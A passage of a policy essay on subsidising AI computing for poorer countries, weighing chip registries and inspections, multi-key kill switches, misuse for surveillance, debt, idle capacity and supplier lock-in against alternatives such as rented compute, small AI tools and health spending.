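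The act might not require electronic checks, since it would also accept company statements or audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. An AI agreement should therefore allow inspections at short notice.

A registry of chips would be more useful if it also recorded who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already requires applicants for some licences to list remote users linked to certain countries. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an earlier American programme offered pre-approval to foreign data centres if the host government promised to keep the technology "safe and secure". A common fund could combine both ideas and approve a site once instead of reviewing every shipment.

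Staged payments can discourage a state from reselling its chips. In the two-stage purchase described earlier, the state first receives 500 chips and expects a $16 million grant towards the second stage. Selling all 500 at the hypothetical price of $36,000 each would gain the state $9 million but lose it the grant, so keeping them is in its interest. The fund would still need a registry and inspections, because an official who sold the chips and kept the money would not bear the state's loss.

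Limits on cluster size have to fall over time because better software lets the same chips train an equally capable model faster. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s would need four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If software keeps improving at the rate Egan gives, in two years the same chips will be able to train an equally capable model in about six months. Egan recommends that the United States keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies while supplying partners with smaller systems. That would suit most poorer states now, but the definition of "smaller" would need updating every year or two.

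If a state mainly wants to run and adapt models, renting computing gives donors the most protection for the least money, though the operator must still check who is using it.

### Who holds the switch

A kill switch makes help safer for donors but less reliable for recipients, who have reason to be suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued against building them in.

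A supplier can already cut off access to computing that a state rents, but reliable remote suspension of state-owned chips under international control is still only a proposal.

The conflict is real when one supplier controls the switch and can use it for any reason, but it is much smaller when several independent parties share control. Suppose the supplier, the inspection body and a panel chosen by recipient states each hold one key. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly voting to cut off an honest state, and the same chance of wrongly refusing to act on a real breach. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the three err independently.

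| Keys needed | Chance of cutting off an honest state | Chance of ignoring a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| One, held by the supplier | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of the three keys makes the system safer for both donors and recipients than requiring one, but this benefit disappears if two of the holders always vote together. Requiring all three protects recipients very well but leaves donors worse off than requiring one. This is a problem for the draft treaty, which requires its council to act by consensus.

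The agreement should also list the grounds for suspension. A short list might include a forbidden training run, chips missing from the registry, refusal of an inspection, and withdrawal from the agreement. A trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations would not be grounds for suspension.

A remote switch also needs a rule for what the chips do when the connection fails. If they keep running until someone orders them to stop, a departing state can disconnect them and go on using them. If they stop as soon as they lose contact, a broken cable could shut down a hospital that relies on them. A compromise would let them run for a fixed period without renewed permission. In 90 days, 2,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 6 percent of Belfield's threshold but six times the draft treaty's limit on training. To stay within the treaty's limit, the period for that many chips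 could be no more than two weeks.

These limits can serve donors and recipients only if the supplier cannot bypass them. For rented machines, the protection is a contract, perhaps backed by the deposit that a supplier state would forfeit for a breach. For owned chips, the hardware would have to require two keys, and engineers would need to convince both sides that there was no other means of access.

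### Surveillance by the recipient

An approved government could itself misuse its computing, for example to track critics, while complying fully with rules against dangerous training runs. O'Keefe's common standards cover only catastrophic risks, and the draft treaty concentrates on superintelligence. The Council of Europe's AI convention protects human rights, but it lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security.

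Limits on system size also cannot prevent surveillance, because it needs so little computing. If a state used the small 8-billion-parameter model to read 50 messages a day from each of 10 million people, at 30 tokens a message, it would need about seven H100s at the speed assumed for training. Even if the real figure were several times higher, it would be a tiny part of a 2,000-chip system.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The effect may differ in size in the states discussed here, because China is richer and makes its own systems.

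A donor that pays for the machines shares responsibility for how they are used, while an ordinary chip seller can leave that to the buyer's laws. The fund could limit its support to named services, exclude police and intelligence agencies, publish the list of users, and let citizens complain to an independent body. It cannot fully control the effect of its money, because a grant for hospital computing may free part of the state's own budget for surveillance.

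Making surveillance a ground for remote suspension would weaken the case for a short list of grounds, because governments disagree about which surveillance is legitimate policing and which is repression. Withholding the next instalment or voucher would be a better penalty, because the donor would stop paying for further abuse while hospitals that share the machines could keep using them.

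## Debt, idle machines, dependence and other uses of the money

A state that guards every chip and obeys every rule can still lose from the deal. It may owe money for machines that stand idle, or come to rely on a supplier that later cuts it off. The same money might also have done more good if spent on electricity or medicine.

### Debt

A government is in debt distress when it cannot pay its creditors on time or has to renegotiate what it owes. In 2025 the IMF judged roughly half of the nearly 70 poor countries whose debts it assesses to be in debt distress or at high risk of it. The World Bank's December 2025 debt report found that from 2022 to 2024, developing countries as a group paid foreign creditors $741 billion more than they received in new loans. In October 2026 the head of the IMF was still urging rich and poor countries to cut debt faster, according to ABC News' *IMF chief urges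 countries to do more to curb debt* (2026).

The yearly instalment of $27.7 million on a $100 million loan would hardly matter to India, but it would take 2 percent of tax revenue in a state with a $10 billion economy that collects 14 percent of GDP in taxes. A default would cost far more. Zambia stopped paying its bondholders in November 2020 and did not settle with them until June 2024.

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026) argues that high public debt leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, and that governments often measure the full cost of such policy badly. Much of that cost never appears as a loan. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* notes that Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and cheaper electricity, and that India has promised foreign cloud companies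 a tax holiday until 2047. A discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load would cost $26 million a year, almost as much as the instalment on the $100 million loan.

The center still wants poorer countries to take part in AI. It recommends better governance and conditions in which businesses can use existing AI. Its argument is strong against borrowing to buy machines but much weaker against a grant or a computing voucher, which adds no debt, unless the donor takes the money from other aid.

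### What an idle machine costs

Suppose the $100 million system has 2,000 H100s. Over five years they could supply 87.6 million chip-hours. The state pays $138.7 million to the bank and about $12 million in running costs, or $1.72 for every hour the chips could work. Most of this cost stays the same whether anyone uses them or not, so the cost of a useful hour is:

cost per useful hour = total cost / (available hours × share used)

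Owning costs the state less than renting only if this figure is below the rental price, which was $2.74 in October 2026. The last column shows the share of available hours the state must use to break even.

| How the state pays | Cost per hour at 80% use | Cost per hour at 20% use | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at 12% | $2.15 | $8.60 | 63% |
| Loan at 4% | $1.77 | $7.09 | 52% |
| 40% subsidy, rest borrowed at 12% | $1.36 | $5.43 | 40% |

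An owner who keeps the machines busy therefore pays less than the market rent, while an unsubsidised owner who uses them 20 percent of the time pays about three times the market rent. But the comparison assumes that rents stay at $2.74 for five years. If the rent for equal performance fell by a third each year, in line with the recent trend in hardware, it would average $1.44. The state with the 12 percent loan could then never break even, and the subsidised state would need 75 percent use to do so. Rents rose during 2026 because chips were scarce, so anyone who bought in 2025 has done well so far. A finance ministry that buys now is relying on the shortage to last.

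Many poorer states would struggle to keep 2,000 chips busy. If a chip runs the small 8-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, a 1,000-token answer takes 0.4 seconds. A national service that gives a million such answers a day would occupy about five chips. Larger models need more chips, and so do AI agents, which may use 100,000 tokens on one task. A million agent tasks a day on the same small model would occupy about 460 chips. The case for a $100 million system depends on heavy uses that few ministries in poorer states have yet planned.

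Perhaps a fifth of the chips in India's subsidised pool were busy in early 2026, which shows that low use is a danger even in a country with a large software industry. Papua New Guinea fared worse with an ordinary data centre. Its government borrowed about $53 million from China's Export-Import Bank for a national centre, which Huawei built and which opened in 2018. A review for the government in 2020 found that the centre had fallen into disrepair because too little money had been set aside to run it, that software licences had expired, and that there were serious security flaws. Australia, which competes with China for influence there, paid for the review, but the lack of operating money was easy to verify.

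Government computing projects often fail. Richard Heeks, who studies technology in international development, estimated in 2003 that 35 percent of e-government projects in developing countries failed completely and another 50 percent failed partly. His figures are old and are based on a modest number of cases.

#### One Laptop per Child

The best-tested program for handing out computers is One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2005. The nonprofit designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for schoolchildren and expected them to learn largely by exploring. Peru bought more than 800,000 of the laptops.

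Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues ran a randomised trial in about 320 rural Peruvian schools. Computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18 in the schools that received laptops. After 15 months the researchers found no effect on test scores in mathematics or language, but some gains in general reasoning. Hardly any of the schools had internet access. A later study followed 531 schools for ten years and found no significant effect on academic performance or on whether pupils finished secondary school or went to university. Pupils became better at using computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

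The laptop trials are a reason not to judge a programme by the number of machines it delivers, although data centres differ from school laptops and ministries may plan better than Peru did. The World Bank similarly says that data centres risk becoming "stranded infrastructure" without skilled people, start-ups and affordable energy.

### Dependence on one supplier

Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. With AI chips, it begins with the software. Programmers usually write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. Code that relies directly on CUDA will not run on chips from AMD or Huawei until someone converts and retests it. Cloud customers can also be locked in if they build on services that only one company offers, or must pay to move their data out.

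Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for computing, and switching to a rival would cost $5 million in rewriting and testing. If it expects to need the service for five more years, its supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than the rival before switching would save the ministry money. Free access can later create the same dependence. The World Bank describes how a provider can use data from free users to improve its product, tie those users to its platform, and then start charging.

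The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* describes failed deployments, inexperienced vendors and expensive lock-in when governments bought technology before AI. It puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at $5.4 trillion a year, so these governments have considerable buying power if they buy together.

#### Access as political pressure

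Governments and companies have already cut off digital services for political reasons, sometimes within days:

- In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the European Union put sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services soon afterwards. India itself had imposed no such sanctions.
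- In 2019 Adobe announced that it would close all accounts in Venezuela to comply with an American order. It reversed the decision after the US government gave it a licence.
- In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it had been supplying, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia. Access returned within about a week.

About two weeks before the Ukrainian suspension, Reuters reported that American negotiators in talks over Ukraine's minerals had also raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, denied the report.

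None of these cases involved AI chips. In India and Venezuela, companies were obeying sanctions and wanted nothing from the customer, while in Ukraine a government was bargaining. A ministry that depends on foreign computing still has to plan for both situations.

A supplier may not need to make a threat to influence a country that depends on it. The World Bank points to the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States were slower or stayed out. These ties may reflect shared interests as well as pressure, so the pattern is at most suggestive.

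#### Defences

The most obvious defence against dependence is to buy from several suppliers. The World Bank warns that the parts must then work together and may fall under conflicting national rules. A small state could instead keep one main supplier and test every year whether its essential services also run on another supplier's machines.

Open models and common programming frameworks such as PyTorch make that test cheaper because they run on several makers' chips. Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to adopt common purchasing rules that require data portability and interoperability, at a level that developing economies can also meet. If vendors had to meet the same standard in the G7's much larger markets, a poorer state would not have to negotiate for it alone.

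A continuity clause requires a supplier to keep a service running for a fixed period, say 180 days, after either side ends the contract. It helps when a company raises its prices or leaves a market. It would probably not have helped Nayara, because a company facing sanctions will usually obey the government and risk a lawsuit from the customer. Protection against governments has to come from a promise by the supplier state under a multilateral AI agreement, backed by insurance or a shared reserve.

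Owning machines reduces dependence less than it seems to. The World Bank calls the pursuit of "AI sovereignty", or control over one's own AI infrastructure, a possible development trap. A local data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and the home country of a foreign cloud company may be able to demand data from it. If every country builds its own system, all of them lose the savings of scale, especially small countries. This argument is convincing against complete self-sufficiency, but a state that owns some chips has longer than a renter to find another supplier after a cut-off.

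### The case for small AI

The *World Development Report 2026* divides a country's options into three steps, each more expensive than the one before. Adopting AI means using existing tools, such as a chatbot that helps teachers plan lessons. Adapting it means changing a tool to suit local languages, laws and conditions, usually by building on an open model. Advancing it means building frontier models and the data centres behind them. The World Bank expects most developing countries to gain the most from adapting. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said at the launch that they "do not need large models or big data centers" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*).

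Adapting imported tools matters because they can fail in new surroundings. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures that nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical tool built on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

The World Bank prefers "small AI", tools that do narrow tasks and work where power, internet access and devices are scarce. Some run on a phone without a connection. Others use a large model in a distant data centre but reach people by voice call or text message. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil.

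There is still little rigorous evidence for such tools. Of 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, only 57 tested a tool for front-line care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and 17 of those measured its causal effect on health, quality or efficiency. A tool that works in one trial may not work when rolled out nationally. Still, a failed small project costs far less than an empty data centre, and a government can stop it at once.

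The World Bank supports vouchers, bulk purchases of cloud time and shared regional data centres, but it objects to spending on large machines before the electricity, connections and skills are in place. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people had electricity in 2023, and about a quarter used the internet in 2024.

### Will markets spread AI unaided?

If poorer countries will soon get good AI anyway, a subsidy may be redundant. Dennis and colleagues find some support for this possibility. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama 2 model, hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling. Open models have since stayed close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model trailed the best publicly available closed model by about three months.

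Use of AI has spread quickly too, but unevenly. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. By April 2025, ChatGPT had reached nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries but only 0.7 percent in low-income ones, where far fewer people are online. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people worldwide are offline.

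Markets seem able to supply models without help, which weakens the case for paying poorer states to train their own. Markets are less likely to serve people who cannot pay, or languages with few customers. Villagers without a signal also cannot use a model, even if it is free. As the Center for Global Development points out, new infrastructure takes years to bring benefits, while text messages and voice lines are available now.

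### Four ways to spend $100 million

The table below includes five years of running costs for owned chips. The prices of household connections and smartphones are round assumptions. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that saving a life through its top programmes, such as malaria prevention, costs very roughly $5,000.

| Use | What $100 million buys | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 63 million useful chip-hours at 80% use, 16 million at 20% | Whether there is enough work for them |
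| Rented chips | 36 million chip-hours, bought as needed | Whether rents rise |
| Electricity and connectivity | 50,000 household connections at $1,000 and 1 million smartphones at $50 | Whether poor households can afford to use them |
| Health | About 20,000 lives | Whether programmes can grow at the same cost |

Spending on electricity can also disappoint. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram offered rural Kenyan households grid connections at randomly assigned prices and found that the households valued them at much less than they cost to build. Reliable power for clinics, schools and businesses may be a better investment, and AI computing also requires a reliable supply. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* describes AI infrastructure as "fundamentally an energy problem".

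Health spending is the hardest alternative for computing to match, but the first few chips might match it. For $5,000, a ministry can rent an H100 for 76 days, long enough for the small model to give about 16 million answers. If one of those answers saved a life, the computing would be as good a buy as malaria prevention. The main costs of the service would then be nurses, phones and medicines. The two-thousandth chip is much harder to justify, because by then the most valuable uses already have all the computing they need. A few million dollars of computing could therefore be an excellent use of aid even if $100 million would be a poor one.

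### When owning is worth it

Supporters of public investment in computing have several replies, but most of them do not require a state to own a large system.

**Local languages.** Companies have little reason to serve small languages, so public money is justified. The main shortage is data. Most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio. A partnership in Malawi raised the total for Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under $10 an hour, or around $100,000 in all. Even training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost only about $1.4 million in rented computing. The need to serve local languages therefore supports paying for access to computing and for data.

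**Sensitive data** is a better reason to own machines. A state may not want its tax or medical records in a foreign company's data centre, where another country's courts might gain access to them. Just 50 chips, costing about $2.5 million at the example's prices, could produce more than 10 million short answers a day, enough for many government services.

A small system of this kind would also teach people how to run AI hardware. Engineers can learn most of the other skills, such as adapting and testing models, on rented machines.

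A government that can move some of its work to its own chips has more bargaining power because it can refuse a bad offer. Countries can also gain leverage by buying together, and Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution* calls on them to pool resources and develop shared infrastructure. A shared regional system would also let members do larger projects. The paper objects to campaigns for "frugal AI" on the grounds that they imply developers in poorer countries cannot be trusted to make sustainable choices. The same objection applies to small AI if donors treat it as an upper limit.

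Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, makes a more ambitious case for ownership. He assumes that AI and robots will come to drive growth in rich countries, and concludes that poor countries must accumulate such machines or fall far behind. If he is right, paid access will not be enough. But his advice is mainly about productive machines in private firms, so it supports loans to companies with paying customers more than it supports a ministry's data centre, especially since chips lose value quickly.

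CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* recommends that the World Bank and the IMF make AI infrastructure a core part of their lending, as ports and roads once were. The comparison suits power lines, fibre-optic cables and buildings, but not short-lived chips.

States can save money by buying AI chips later. On the recent trend, a state that waits a year pays a third less for the same performance. The *World Development Report 2026* reports that American telecommunications companies built so much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s that only 2.7 percent of it was in use when the industry crashed in 2002. If AI investment also outruns demand, latecomers may be able to buy chips cheaply. But they may wait longer and pay more if the chip shortage continues or export rules tighten.

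Delay is more certain to harm what money cannot buy quickly, such as trained staff, local data and officials who know which tools work. A state can start developing all of these now with rented computing, and will then have a much better idea of how many machines it could keep busy.
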